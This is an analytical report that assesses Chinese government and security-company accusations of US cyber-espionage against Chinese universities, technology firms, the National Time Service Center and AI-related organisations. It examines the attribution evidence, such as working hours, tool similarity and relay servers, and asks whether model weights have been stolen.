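CVERC counts 41 NSA tools in the attack. According to the text on Baidu Baike, 16 are identical to tools in the Shadow Brokers leak. Another 23 have a "genetic similarity" of up to 97%, and CVERC says they differ only in their settings. The last two match nothing in the leak, and CVERC assigns them to the NSA because they need to work with other NSA tools.

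Press accounts have reported these numbers imprecisely. China Daily's *China discloses more evidence of cyber attacks by US security agency* (2022) describes 23 types as 97% similar to the NSA's, but the original wording is "as high as 97%". SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* calls the 41 tools "41 malware families and tools", which suggests more variety than there was. CVERC names only 13 different programs. It found 14 versions of one, 12 of another and three of a third. Those 29 versions and the other ten programs add up to 39, so the total of 41 apparently counts versions.

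The 16 identical tools are the best evidence here, if CVERC found them where it says it did. The 97% similarity figure is hard to interpret because CVERC doesn't explain how it was measured. Two copies of a program with different settings would score that high, but so would a leaked tool that somebody else had modified slightly.

If the infections date from after the August 2016 leak, someone else could have used the leaked tools to carry them out. CVERC says that some of the software was on Chinese machines before the leak, and that TAO's own staff had therefore very probably used it. Infections that early would rule out nearly everyone else. But CVERC gives no example, and readers can't look for one because the years have been removed from the dates.

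### Office hours in America

Two of the tools need a person at the keyboard, so the times they were used show when someone was working. CVERC found that 98% of the attacks took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in Beijing, which it equates with 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the US East Coast. It found none at weekends by US time, on Independence Day, over the three days of the Memorial Day weekend or at Christmas. *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, translates these findings.

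Investigators in many countries use hours of activity to infer where hackers are based. The method is a reasonable way to narrow down a list of suspects, but it can't do much more. Much of Canada and Latin America keeps similar hours to the United States, and a hacker who wanted to look American could work US hours. The holidays add less evidence than they seem to, because two of the three Memorial Day dates are a Saturday and a Sunday that CVERC has already counted as weekend days. Apart from Christmas, that leaves two weekdays a year. A team that was active on half of all weekdays would miss both by chance one year in four.

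CVERC's examples fit its pattern poorly. The text of 27 September gives the starting times of 14 intrusions, and five fall outside the seven-hour window, one as late as 10:41 a.m. Beijing time. Examples need not be typical, but five of 14 is a strange selection if only 2% of attacks fell outside the window. All five fall within office hours in Hawaii, where Snowden worked for the NSA. That may explain them, but it also shows how easily an investigator can find an American office whose hours fit.

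Another oddity makes it less likely that the account was invented. In one example, the intruders break into a telecom operator's server at 22:53 Beijing time and save the stolen data at 15:02 "the same day", nearly eight hours before they got in. Servers often keep their logs in Universal Time, and 15:02 Universal Time is 23:02 in Beijing, nine minutes after the break-in. The investigators probably copied a real log and forgot to convert one of the times.

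### Keyboards, a typing error and two companies

CVERC says the attackers used American English, American keyboards and software in English. This is very weak evidence, because hackers all over the world use English software and the American keyboard layout is standard in China too. The investigators say they learned this during a long period of tracking and "counter-infiltration". If that means they got into the attackers' own machines, they may know far more than they have published.

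The operator's error is more specific evidence. At 5:36 one morning in May, someone trying to take over a device deep in the university's network ran a script without changing one of its settings. The script failed and returned an error message that contained the path "../etc/autoutils". CVERC calls this a directory and says the name is unique to TAO's tools. The message also gives a line number, 4569, so "autoutils" must be a program file rather than a directory, but the name could still identify the toolkit.

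The message has the same weakness as the tools. CVERC presumably recognised the name from the leaked files, and anyone with those files could run the same program and make the same mistake, deliberately or not. CVERC also doesn't explain how it saw an error on the attacker's side. SecurityWeek notes that government hackers often give themselves away through mistakes, and that skilled ones often plant false clues.

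CVERC also says that two cover companies, Jackson Smith Consultants and Mueller Diversified Systems, bought IP addresses in Egypt, the Netherlands and Colombia from the American provider Terremark, and that TAO staff bought web domains under the name Amanda Ramirez. It claims to have more than 60 contracts between NSA cover companies and American telecom firms, and about 170 electronic files. It lists four IP addresses in the United States from which the attackers controlled their relays.

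The contracts would be the strongest evidence if they are real, because a copycat could not have produced them with leaked software. But CVERC has published none of them, and it hides the last part of each address. It also does not say how it obtained private contracts between American companies, which a search of a university's computers in Xi'an would be unlikely to turn up. The relays are no easier to check. Some were at Kyoto University and the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which also appear in the Shadow Brokers' list of hacked machines. This overlap would be expected if the NSA reused its relays, but the list was public by 2022, so someone else could have drawn on it.

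### Lau's review and the NSA's answer

The case attracted little attention from Western specialists until February 2025, when Lina Lau, an Australian security researcher, brought the Chinese material together in English in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (Lau). Lau warned that no independent source had verified the allegations and said the aim was only to share what Chinese investigators were publishing. The review is a good guide to the claims but adds no new evidence for them, and it has some mistakes. For example, Lau writes that the cover companies bought the four American addresses, whereas CVERC connects the companies with the foreign ones.

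The Washington Times (2025) asked the NSA whether Lau's account was accurate. A senior official replied at length about the agency's work to protect American networks and about Chinese hacking, but did not deny that the NSA had hacked the university. The lack of a denial is very weak evidence, because the agency has a policy of silence and would probably have answered the same way if it had not hacked the university.

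The NSA was probably inside the university's network, most likely in the mid-2010s. The tools, the relays and the choice of victim all fit what other sources show about the agency. No single piece of CVERC's evidence would convince a sceptic, since a copycat could have staged most of it and a government could have made up the rest. But a copycat would have had to spend a long time inside a Chinese defence university mainly to get the NSA blamed. The Chinese government had a clearer motive to exaggerate, having just given up what Pekingnology calls its "silent victim" approach to American hacking. Still, the thefts it describes are mundane, and if it had invented them it would surely have chosen something more alarming.

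### What the intruders took

The 140 gigabytes of stolen data that many accounts of the case mention is CVERC's figure for more than ten thousand attacks on targets throughout China "in recent years". CVERC gives no total for the university. Qihoo 360's own version of the report, which Baidu Baike also reproduces, omits the figure and says only that the attackers are "suspected" of having stolen valuable data.

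Everything that CVERC lists as stolen from the university was material for running a computer network, including administrators' passwords, router and firewall settings, system logs, and records of commands that staff had typed. On one occasion the intruders copied 14 scripts for routine jobs such as making backups and checking the power supply. On another they took 60 system files, some containing scrambled passwords.

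Lau writes that the attackers allegedly stole "classified research data", and The Washington Times and SecurityWeek repeated the claim. Neither of CVERC's September texts lists research data among the stolen files. The intruders may still have taken some. With the administrators' passwords, they could probably have opened many research servers, and a defence university is unlikely to want to publicise such a loss.

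CVERC says that the intruders used the passwords to log in to the firewalls of Chinese telecom operators as if they were authorised staff, reached the customer databases and looked up several people "with sensitive identities". Global Times' *US cyberattack against leading Chinese aviation university intended to control infrastructure equipment* (2022) quotes an unnamed source who describes this as the purpose of the whole operation. If the source is right, the NSA valued the university at least partly as a way into other networks, as it probably valued Tsinghua.

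## Chinese government accusations since 2023

The break-in at Northwestern Polytechnical University probably happened about ten years ago, so it is a poor guide to what US agencies can do now. Since 2023 Chinese agencies have accused the United States of much more recent intrusions. Some of the alleged victims were technology companies, and in two cases the intruders reportedly reached servers that held the company's software code. Chinese officials don't describe any of these victims as an AI developer, but the cases are the closest they have come to alleging theft from one.

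### The materials institute and the energy company

On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, announced that it had "handled" two attacks on Chinese technology organisations. It blamed a "suspected" US intelligence agency without naming one, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*. CNCERT describes itself as a non-governmental, non-profit centre, but China Daily says the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads it. On 17 January 2025 CNCERT published a report on each case. It dropped the word "suspected" without explaining why, and still named no agency.

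One victim was an institute that designs and researches advanced materials. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* gives CNCERT's account in English. On 19 August 2024 the intruders used a flaw in the institute's document-management system to steal an administrator's password. Two days later they logged in and installed a backdoor and a program for collecting stolen files. Both ran in the server's memory and left nothing on its hard disk. The document system was a Chinese product, according to Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025), so replacing foreign software would not have kept these intruders out.

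The same system could send software updates to the staff's computers. On 6, 8 and 16 November, the intruders used it to install a program on 276 of them. The program searched for files containing keywords and sent copies abroad. The keywords were closely related to the institute's work and changed each time. The intruders took 4.98 gigabytes, or about 18 megabytes per computer, which suggests that they were picking out documents rather than copying whole disks. CNCERT did not publish the keywords, which would be the best clue to whether the intruders wanted military or commercial secrets.

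The other victim was a large company in smart energy and digital information. CNCERT's *美网络攻击我国某智慧能源和数字信息大型高科技企业事件调查报告* (2025) describes how the intruders used two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the company's email software, to take over its mail server. They then gained control of more than 30 devices, including the servers for code management, testing, development and file storage. They disguised one of their programs as part of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. They exported the email of senior managers and important departments, but took only messages from certain dates from the fullest mailboxes, to keep the transfers small and avoid notice.

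According to CNCERT, the intruders took 1.03 gigabytes through a backdoor on the code server on 26 July 2023. CNCERT gives this figure as an example, so the total could be much larger, but Global Times presents it as the total from the code server, the development server and other systems. CNCERT describes the stolen material as project data and project-management files, not source code. The intruders controlled the server that held the code and could presumably have copied it, but CNCERT doesn't say that they did.

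Both break-ins probably happened, since the details given are specific and mostly mundane. On 2 May 2023, for example, the intruders at the energy company took a network diagram, a table of equipment settings and an internal request to buy a gateway.

The evidence that the intruders were American is much weaker. The backdoor at the materials institute was a widely used open-source program that anyone could have installed. CNCERT describes the tools used at the energy company in more detail but does not match them to any known American software. The intruders there carried out more than 30 attacks in six months and rarely reused a relay server, which suggests a careful, well-funded group, but many states have such groups. CNCERT also published a partial list of the relays' addresses, in countries such as Germany, Finland and Romania, but these are little help in identifying the attackers.

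### Checking the working hours

CNCERT's main published reason for blaming the United States is the intruders' working hours. It says the attacks in both cases took place mostly between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, which it equates with 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on the US East Coast. It also says they came mainly on US weekdays and never on major US holidays.

China does not change its clocks, so Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer and 13 in winter. The attacks on the energy company took place between May and October 2023, when Washington was on daylight saving time, so CNCERT's conversion is right.

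The conversion to Washington time is partly wrong for the materials institute. American clocks went back on 3 November 2024, three days before the first keyword search, so the November window was 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. in Washington, which still looks like office hours. The installation of the backdoor on 21 August fits office hours less well, because CGTN gives the time as 12 p.m., and noon in Beijing was midnight in Washington. If the translator meant midnight, it was noon in Washington and the installation fits. The last search took place on a Saturday in Beijing, but it could still fit the weekday pattern because it was Friday in Washington until 1 p.m. Beijing time.

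Even an accurate pattern would be weak evidence, as it was in the university case. A Chinese company's IT staff are mostly asleep between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and an intruder from any country might prefer those hours. Someone who only wanted to avoid the staff would work weekends too, so the weekday pattern suggests the intruders had office jobs, though not necessarily in the US. The lack of attacks on US holidays again adds very little, because the energy company's intruders attacked about once every four weekdays, and at that rate they would miss Memorial Day, Independence Day and Labor Day by chance nearly half the time.

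CNCERT gives no count of attacks by hour, whereas investigators in the university case at least published a percentage. A few months later, CNCERT reported exactly the same ten-hour window for a third victim. This could be because one team worked regular shifts or because an investigator reused a sentence. The uncorrected hour in November makes a reused sentence a little more likely.

### A cryptography company's code

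The third victim was a large supplier of commercial cryptography products, which protect things like bank payments and phone traffic. In April 2025, *中方再次披露美情报机构对我网攻事件* (Guo, 2025) reported CNCERT's finding that the intruders had exploited a zero-day in the company's customer records software and installed a Trojan there on 5 March 2024. On 20 May they started attacking the company's code management system.

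Between May and July they took 6.2 gigabytes from the code system, which had 44 users and held the code for three cryptography research projects. By September they had also taken 950 megabytes of customer data. The customer system contained more than 10,000 contract orders, some from government departments, showing what each customer had bought and at what price.

This is the best match for claim 3, the theft of code and engineering secrets, although the victim did not make AI. People familiar with the case told Guo that the intruders had taken project code. They thought the intruders wanted to find flaws in the products or plant malicious code in them, and then spy on the government departments that used them. The NSA wanted Huawei's source code for a similar purpose, and this motive would explain the interest in the customer list. It would apply less to an AI developer, unless Chinese government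 offices were running its software.

The 6.2 gigabytes is the largest theft from a single company in these accusations. A large AI model can be about a hundred times that size, but the intruders may have been able to move more data than they did. They took what the company had, and the code for three projects may not have filled much more than 6 gigabytes.

In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China accused US intelligence agencies of attacking universities, research institutes and companies that do military work. In one of its cases, attackers broke into a major defence company through Microsoft Exchange. From July 2022 to July 2023 they controlled the server that managed users' access rights and used it to take over more than 50 important devices, China Daily reported. Attacks on the defence sector grew after the Northwestern Polytechnical University case became public in 2022,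 according to Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors*. The intrusion at the defence company had begun by July 2022, two months before China accused the NSA over the university.

Exchange is a poor clue to who they were. Many organisations use it, and its flaws have attracted intruders from several countries, including the Chinese group that Western governments blamed for a wave of Exchange break-ins in 2021. (Exchange was also the way in for NightEagle, a group that Chinese researchers have accused of attacking AI developers.)

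### The Harbin accusation

In April 2025 Chinese police named individual hackers, as the US Department of Justice often does. The case concerned the Asian Winter Games, which the northeastern city of Harbin had hosted in February. CVERC, which had accused the NSA in the university case, had reported on 3 April that the Games faced about 270,000 attacks from abroad, mostly from addresses in countries including the United States and the Netherlands, according to NetEase's *官方披露!哈尔滨亚冬会遭境外攻击27万次*. Totals this large usually include automated scans, which reach every computer on the internet. An American address is also weak evidence of an American attacker, and CNCERT's reports describe US hackers working through servers in Europe.

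On 15 April the Harbin police put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list: Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson. They also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement, without specifying what the universities had done. Chen, Master and Lee reported the details from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. The NSA had allegedly tried to steal athletes' personal data and attacked energy, transport, water, communications and defence research organisations in Heilongjiang province. The police also suspected it of activating backdoors already present in Microsoft Windows. The three alleged agents had also allegedly taken part in attacks on Huawei.

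Some Chinese accounts added that the attackers had used AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Chen and colleagues do not mention agents. A victim would find their use hard to establish, because server logs record requests but not whether a person or a program composed them.

Western specialists were sceptical. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that he would expect the NSA to target systems of "measurable impact", and that he read the announcement as "narrative control". The police had also listed power, water and defence research among the targets, which weakens his first point. Morgan Wright of the Center for Digital Government thought the Games would have offered plenty of intelligence. But he said Virginia Tech had been accused because it was an academic centre in an NSA programme, and that it had no classified NSA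 facilities from which to run such an operation. SC Media's *China’s allegation that NSA hacked Asian Winter Games draws suspicion* also quotes the security consultant John Bambenek, who said it was impossible to know whether the NSA had done it, the police had made a mistake or the whole story was disinformation.

The names could be important evidence, but the police have not shown how they found them. Investigators who can identify individual attackers usually have more evidence than the time of the attack. Qihoo 360, which helped with the investigation, says only that it found clues pointing to the NSA's TAO unit and relevant personnel. Outside observers currently cannot tell whether the three people work for the NSA.

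### The National Time Service Center

The most detailed accusation since 2023 concerns the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The center generates China's standard time, which banks, power grids, phone networks and the armed forces rely on.

On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into China's National Time Service Centre. According to CGTN (2025), the ministry said that from 25 March 2022 the agency exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take over the phones of several staff. The ministry said that from 18 April 2023 the agency used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and study its network. It also said that between August 2023 and June 2024 the agency used 42 tools against several internal systems and tried to get into the high-precision ground-based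 timing system to plant the means to disable it. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post, according to the Associated Press's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025).

CNCERT then published a technical report. According to the Chinese text in Global Times, the intruders reached the phones of more than ten staff and took contacts, text messages, photographs and locations. CNCERT links the phone intrusions to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the Russian company Kaspersky exposed in June 2023 after finding it on its own employees' phones. Kaspersky did not blame any country.

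CNCERT sorts the 42 tools into three groups, for keeping a foothold, building encrypted tunnels and stealing data. The count includes modules and other malicious files, so there were fewer than 42 separate programs. According to CNCERT's findings, which Efficient Ops summarises in English in *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*, the intruders installed an early version of the tunnelling tool on network administrators' computers in August 2023. They had to switch off the antivirus software remotely each time they started the tool. In the spring of 2024 they brought in better versions and more than 20 modules. By June they had reached the server that controlled internet logins and the firewall.

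The best evidence for attribution is the data-stealing tool, whose code CNCERT found very similar to DanderSpritz, an NSA program that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. Anyone could have studied DanderSpritz since then, which weakens this evidence. But the new tool loaded 25 modules and encrypted its traffic more heavily than older NSA software did, and an impostor would have had to build all of that around the leaked code. If the similarity is as close as CNCERT says, continued development by the NSA is the simpler explanation. Some of CNCERT's other comparisons are much weaker evidence. For instance, another tool restarts itself by a method the NSA has used, but criminals use that method too.

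CNCERT calls the intruders' tradecraft world-leading but says that they lack innovation and have hit a bottleneck because of repeated exposure. That conclusion is flattering to those who exposed them, but the traces CNCERT describes are roughly what an agency would leave if it kept improving an old toolkit.

Neither the ministry nor CNCERT has said how much data was stolen from the centre's computers. They may not know. CNCERT says the intruders used up to four layers of encryption on their traffic, which would have made it hard to reconstruct what left the network.

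Breaking in through iPhones would also work against an AI developer. If the ministry is right, the intrusion at the time centre is a real example of the route that Hendrycks and his co-authors described. The intruders took 13 months to get from the phones to the centre's computers and another four to install their main tools. An AI developer might release or replace two models in that time.

### Accusations in 2026

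Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian raised the time centre accusation again in August 2026, complaining that Washington had never responded to it. He spoke the day after the US government seized internet domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, reported his remarks together with new claims from the security industry. Qihoo 360 said that North American groups had attacked Chinese semiconductor, quantum technology and advanced materials organisations during 2025. An unnamed expert said that a group labelled UTG-Q-020 had become active in early 2025, broken into government contractors and reached many government offices through them at the end of the year.

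These claims don't identify a victim or the amount of data stolen. The expert presents UTG-Q-020 as an example of American activity but doesn't explain why.

The main accusations compare as follows.

| Target | Date of the intrusion | Accuser | Alleged loss | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced-materials institute | August to November 2024 | CNCERT | 4.98 GB of files chosen by keyword | Dated steps, some relay addresses, working hours |
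| Smart-energy and digital-information company | May to October 2023 | CNCERT | Executives' email, network settings, 1.03 GB from the code server | Dated steps, descriptions of tools, some relay addresses, working hours |
| Commercial cryptography company | March to September 2024 | CNCERT | 6.2 GB from the code system, 950 MB of customer data | Dated steps, number of relays, working hours |
| Defence company | July 2022 to July 2023 | Cyber Security Association of China | Control of more than 50 devices | Way in and dates |
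| Asian Winter Games and organisations in Heilongjiang | February 2025 | Harbin police, CVERC | Attempted theft of athletes' data, attacks on infrastructure | Three names, attack counts |
| National Time Service Center | March 2022 to June 2024 | Ministry of State Security, CNCERT | Data from staff phones, passwords | Dated steps, analysis of tools, comparison with a leaked NSA tool, server addresses |

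### Recycled leaks and missing proof

*China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), by Dakota Cary, a consultant at the American security company SentinelOne, is the best-known critique of such accusations. Cary found that until 2023, Chinese reports of American hacking recycled old US intelligence leaks. After the middle of that year, the accusers no longer claimed to offer technical proof and simply made their allegations in state media. He also found that some Chinese security companies coordinate the timing of their reports with the government and state media for greater effect. Western reports on Chinese hackers, Cary writes, are credible because of their meticulous technical detail.

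The first criticism is mostly fair, but it doesn't apply to cases like Bvp47, where Pangu Lab went beyond retelling the leak by using a leaked key to identify a backdoor found on a victim's computer.

Cary's criticism of the period after mid-2023 no longer holds in its original form. CNCERT's 2025 reports give dates, methods of entry, partly redacted file names, and server addresses. These details could be of some use to network administrators, but nearly all of them concern how the intruders worked, and very little helps identify them. Even if every technical statement in the January reports is accurate, the intruders' working hours are the only reason they give to suspect Americans.

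The time centre report is stronger evidence because it compares the tools with known NSA code. It would be stronger still if independent researchers confirmed the comparison on samples from the centre. Western security companies' reports also have gaps, since the companies often keep customers' data private, but rival companies usually see the same hackers and can contradict them. Chinese companies that found CNCERT mistaken would have good reasons to keep quiet.

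### Accusation as a counter-narrative

Cary told Dark Reading that China "hopes to change global public opinion on Chinese hacking" (*China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking*). The German researcher Weber (2025) has since developed this argument in *China’s attribution strategy has changed; it’s time for us to catch up*. Weber writes that China used to answer accusations by denying them and complaining about the lack of evidence. Since 2021 it has increasingly replied with accusations of its own, especially when other countries accuse it jointly with the United States. When Japan, Taiwan or Germany acts alone, China usually just ignores or denies the accusation.

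Weber's main example is Volt Typhoon, a group that Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments accused in 2023 of preparing to sabotage American infrastructure for China. In April 2024 CVERC claimed that Western intelligence had invented the group and that the real culprits were ransomware criminals, misrepresenting reports by the security companies ThreatMon and Trellix to support this. China's representative repeated the claim at the United Nations that July. CVERC later published another report on the subject and had it translated into French, German and Japanese, which it had never done before.

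Weber is advising Western governments on how to win this argument and is hardly neutral, but the example damages CVERC's credibility. CVERC misrepresented other people's research in 2024, so it deserves less trust when it describes evidence that nobody else can see. That affects the university case and the attack counts from Harbin more than the January reports, which came from CNCERT, a separate body that answers to the same state.

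The timing also fits the argument, since Beijing seems to keep cases in reserve until it needs one. CNCERT announced its first two cases while Washington was blaming China for Salt Typhoon, a large breach of American phone companies. The Harbin police named their suspects a month after the United States indicted a group of alleged Chinese hackers. The break-in at the energy company ended in October 2023, but CNCERT waited 14 months to mention it, and the ministry waited 16 months after the last date it gave in the time centre case. However, Washington accuses China so often that almost any Chinese announcement would come soon after an American one.

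The political use of the accusations is clearest in the commentary. The ministry had described an attempt to plant the means of sabotage, but China Daily's *Cyber aggression part and parcel of hegemony* (2025) said the NSA's goal was clearly to cripple the timing system, and used the case to call the United States the true "empire of hackers".

None of this makes the accusations false. A government that wants to embarrass a rival will use true stories when it has them, and the NSA's record gives China good reason to expect to find some. The motive mainly affects which cases officials make public and how confidently they present them, and they can easily drop a word like "suspected" from one announcement to the next.

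The energy company and the materials institute were therefore probably hacked. US agencies are plausible suspects, but the public evidence fits several other countries nearly as well. The accusation that the NSA hacked the time centre is better supported and probably right, though it depends on a code comparison by an interested party.

### What a victim might hide

The Chinese government may conceal what US operations have taken, even if it exaggerates what they have done. Hong Kong Free Press reported in September 2022 that China had "rarely made public disclosures of specific attacks". Pangu Lab published details of a backdoor nine years after finding it. Accusations have since become more frequent, but they tend to describe losses that a government can safely admit. The ministry presented the time centre case as a successful defence, in which the danger was removed and the clocks kept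 running. CNCERT withheld the names of all the companies it described as victims.

The theft of an entire unreleased AI model would be much harder to present in that way. Announcing it would embarrass the developer and tell the thieves that someone had discovered their access. The Chinese government might prefer to watch the intruders or feed them false data. The lack of official accusations about stolen weights is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

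CNCERT has not reported an attack on an AI developer. This is some evidence that it knows of none, because it was willing to report that an unnamed cryptography company had lost its code, which was also embarrassing. It could have left an AI developer unnamed too, but the company would have been easier to identify. China has many energy companies but only about a dozen leading AI developers, and their staff and competitors would soon guess which one it was.

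In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published an article on the dangers of AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he did not claim that anyone had used either of them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chinese security companies have spoken more openly about attacks on the country's AI developers.

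## Security researchers' reports on Chinese AI developers

Chinese security companies guard many of the country's technology firms, so they see intrusions that the government never announces. One of the largest, QiAnXin, published the report that comes closest to describing US espionage against Chinese AI developers. It covers a hacking group, apparently in North America, whose targets included organisations working on AI and large language models. Other reports concern DeepSeek, which came under attack in January 2025 and left a database open to the internet in the same month. The reports support the claim that somebody has targeted China's AI sector, and they describe some theft of email but no theft of model weights.

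### NightEagle

QiAnXin says it has tracked the group it calls NightEagle, or APT-Q-95, since 2023. It chose the name NightEagle because the group moves fast and works when it is night in China. QiAnXin presented its findings at a security conference in Malaysia in early July 2025 and published *Exclusive disclosure of the attack activities of the APT group “NightEagle”* (2025) on 4 July. The researchers included the PanGu team, which had earlier published the Bvp47 report.

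QiAnXin's investigation began when it found an altered copy of Chisel, a free program that carries hidden connections in and out of a network, on a customer's computer. The altered copy started itself every four hours, The Hacker News reported. The researchers then found that the intruders had planted a program on the customer's Microsoft Exchange email server and could read anyone's mailbox from outside. The program ran only in the server's memory, so a search of the hard disk would have missed it. The intruders stole email from one victim for nearly a year.

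The group used a separate set of servers and web domains for each victim, so a company that discovered an intrusion learned little about the other victims. Cimpanu (2025) reports in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT* that the group connected the domains to a real server only while someone was using them, which left them disconnected about 99% of the time. If the figure is accurate, each domain was live for about 90 hours a year.

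QiAnXin thinks the group is well funded because it buys so many servers and domains. Criminals can afford those too, but they seldom read a company's mail for a year without demanding payment, so a state or a contractor working for one is more likely to be responsible.

### A flaw that nobody has found

QiAnXin suspects that the intruders got into Exchange through a zero-day, but it has not seen the flaw itself. It recovered only the later part of the attack, when the intruders already had the server's machine key, a secret that Exchange uses to check whether data comes from a trusted source. The researchers say the intruders obtained the key "through unknown means" (Sharma, 2025, *NightEagle hackers exploit Microsoft Exchange flaw to spy on China’s strategic sectors*).

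The group could have obtained the key through an unknown flaw, through an older flaw that the victim was slow to fix, or during an earlier break-in. Sharma writes that the group kept its access for more than a year even after victims had removed the first infections. A stolen key would also explain this, since an intruder who still had a working key could get back in after the server was cleaned.

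Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had reviewed the report and had "not identified any new actionable vulnerabilities to date", but that its investigation was continuing. A zero-day is still possible, because Microsoft may have had too little information to find one, but for now it is only QiAnXin's inference. Without a zero-day, the operation looks less like the work of an agency with exceptional resources.

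The break-ins themselves are better supported. Qihoo 360's *2025年全球高级持续性威胁（APT）研究报告*, an annual survey of state-backed hacking, covers the group APT-C-78, which Cimpanu identifies as NightEagle. On 3 July 2025, the day before QiAnXin published, Qihoo 360 released a tool that checks the memory of Exchange servers for traces of the group. Two competing companies had therefore found much the same thing, although both are Chinese and sell protection against such attacks.

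NightEagle may also have breached the defence company that US actors allegedly controlled through Microsoft Exchange, but that intrusion began in July 2022, before QiAnXin first observed the group. Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes the Cyber Security Association of China, which made the allegation, as little-known and backed by China's internet regulator.

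### Nine in the evening to six in the morning

QiAnXin placed the group in North America because of its working hours. The researchers found that Chisel arrived on victims' computers, and security software recorded attack traffic, only between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time. They said the group never worked overtime. They put it in the "Western 8th Time Zone" (UTC-8, standard time on the US West Coast), according to Cyber Security News' *NightEagle APT Attacking Industrial Systems*.

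The hours fit the East Coast better:

| Place | 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time, in summer | The same hours in winter |
|---|---|---|
| US East Coast | 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| US West Coast | 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. |
| Hawaii | 3 a.m. to noon | 3 a.m. to noon |

A nine-to-five workday on the US East Coast runs from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Beijing during the summer and from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. during the winter. Together, those hours exactly cover QiAnXin's window of 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Staff on the West Coast would have to start work at five or six in the morning to match it.

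Daylight saving time offers a better test of whether the operators follow American office hours. If they do, their activity should shift by an hour in Beijing time every March and November, when American clocks change. An intruder who simply waits for Chinese staff to go home would have no reason to shift. Dated records of the activity, sorted by month, would therefore be much more useful than the overall window of active hours.

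As in the university case, even a perfect fit would not identify an agency, because Ottawa, where Canada's signals intelligence agency is based, is in the same time zone as the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. The NSA's base in Hawaii is a poor fit.

QiAnXin said only that the group was from "a country in North America", though Cimpanu takes the eagle in the group's name as a jab at the United States. Qihoo 360 is just as careful, which is more surprising because it has often accused the NSA by name. Its survey lists APT-C-78 only as North American and has a separate label, APT-C-40, for the NSA. Qihoo 360 evidently did not think it had enough evidence to say that the two were the same.

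The tools don't show who was responsible either. Anyone can download Chisel, and the accounts of NightEagle don't mention a match with leaked NSA code like the one CNCERT reported at the National Time Service Center. The victims are probably the best remaining clue, because they work on chips, quantum technology, AI and weapons, the fields in which the US government most wants to stay ahead of China. A US agency is the most likely culprit, but the evidence is weaker than in the time centre intrusion.

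### Developers or users

QiAnXin mentions AI only briefly, saying in its report that the group has "long targeted" leading companies and institutions in fields including semiconductors, quantum technology, AI, large language models and the military industry. "Targeted" could cover anything from a failed attempt to a year of access. QiAnXin names no victims and doesn't say how many of them worked on AI, so the organisation that had a year of mail stolen could have been a chipmaker rather than an AI developer.

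Its evidence of the group's growing interest in large models seems to come partly from domain names. Sharma reports that the domains the group registered suggested it was following events and had begun to attack Chinese sectors that use large AI models as the market for those models grew. Cyber Security News lists several, including one that imitates an update service for ComfyUI, a free program for making images with AI models, and one that imitates FastAPI, a toolkit often used to put AI models online. Others resemble the names of Synology, which makes storage devices, and Coremail, a Chinese email system.

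Hackers choose such names to make their traffic look routine, so the names are clues to the software their victims were running. ComfyUI is popular with designers and film-makers, and a company that trains language models has no special need for it. The name therefore suggests that the victim was an organisation that uses AI, though it may or may not develop its own models.

A newer claim has the same limit. In August 2026 an unnamed cybersecurity expert told the Global Times that NightEagle had launched sustained attacks on "sectors deploying large-model applications" after the rapid rise of China's large-model industry. The expert also said the group was particularly interested in the development of AI for China's aerospace sector. The aerospace claim is new, and such an interest would suit an agency collecting military intelligence, but the rest repeats what QiAnXin said in 2025. The expert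 may work at QiAnXin, because they called another group UTG-Q-020, a label that follows the company's naming system. The article is therefore poor confirmation of QiAnXin's report.

Qihoo 360's survey puts less emphasis on AI. It lists the group's targets as defence, scientific research, information technology, energy and car manufacturing. Information technology could include AI developers, but the one case the survey describes in detail is an attack on an organisation with a defence background. The group looked for flaws in a website the organisation had built itself. Once inside, the group used the update system of a Chinese security program to install a backdoor on employees' computers.

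Qihoo 360 had accused the CIA of something similar a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Report reveals over 1,300 APT attacks on key Chinese sectors* (2025). But the method isn't evidence of American involvement, because QiAnXin describes OceanLotus, a Southeast Asian group, also sending malicious updates through a Chinese security server. The same QiAnXin article says that NightEagle (APT-Q-95) also targets government networks and computers running Chinese-made systems, to steal government data and learn about future policy. The group appears to have a broad range of intelligence targets, including AI.

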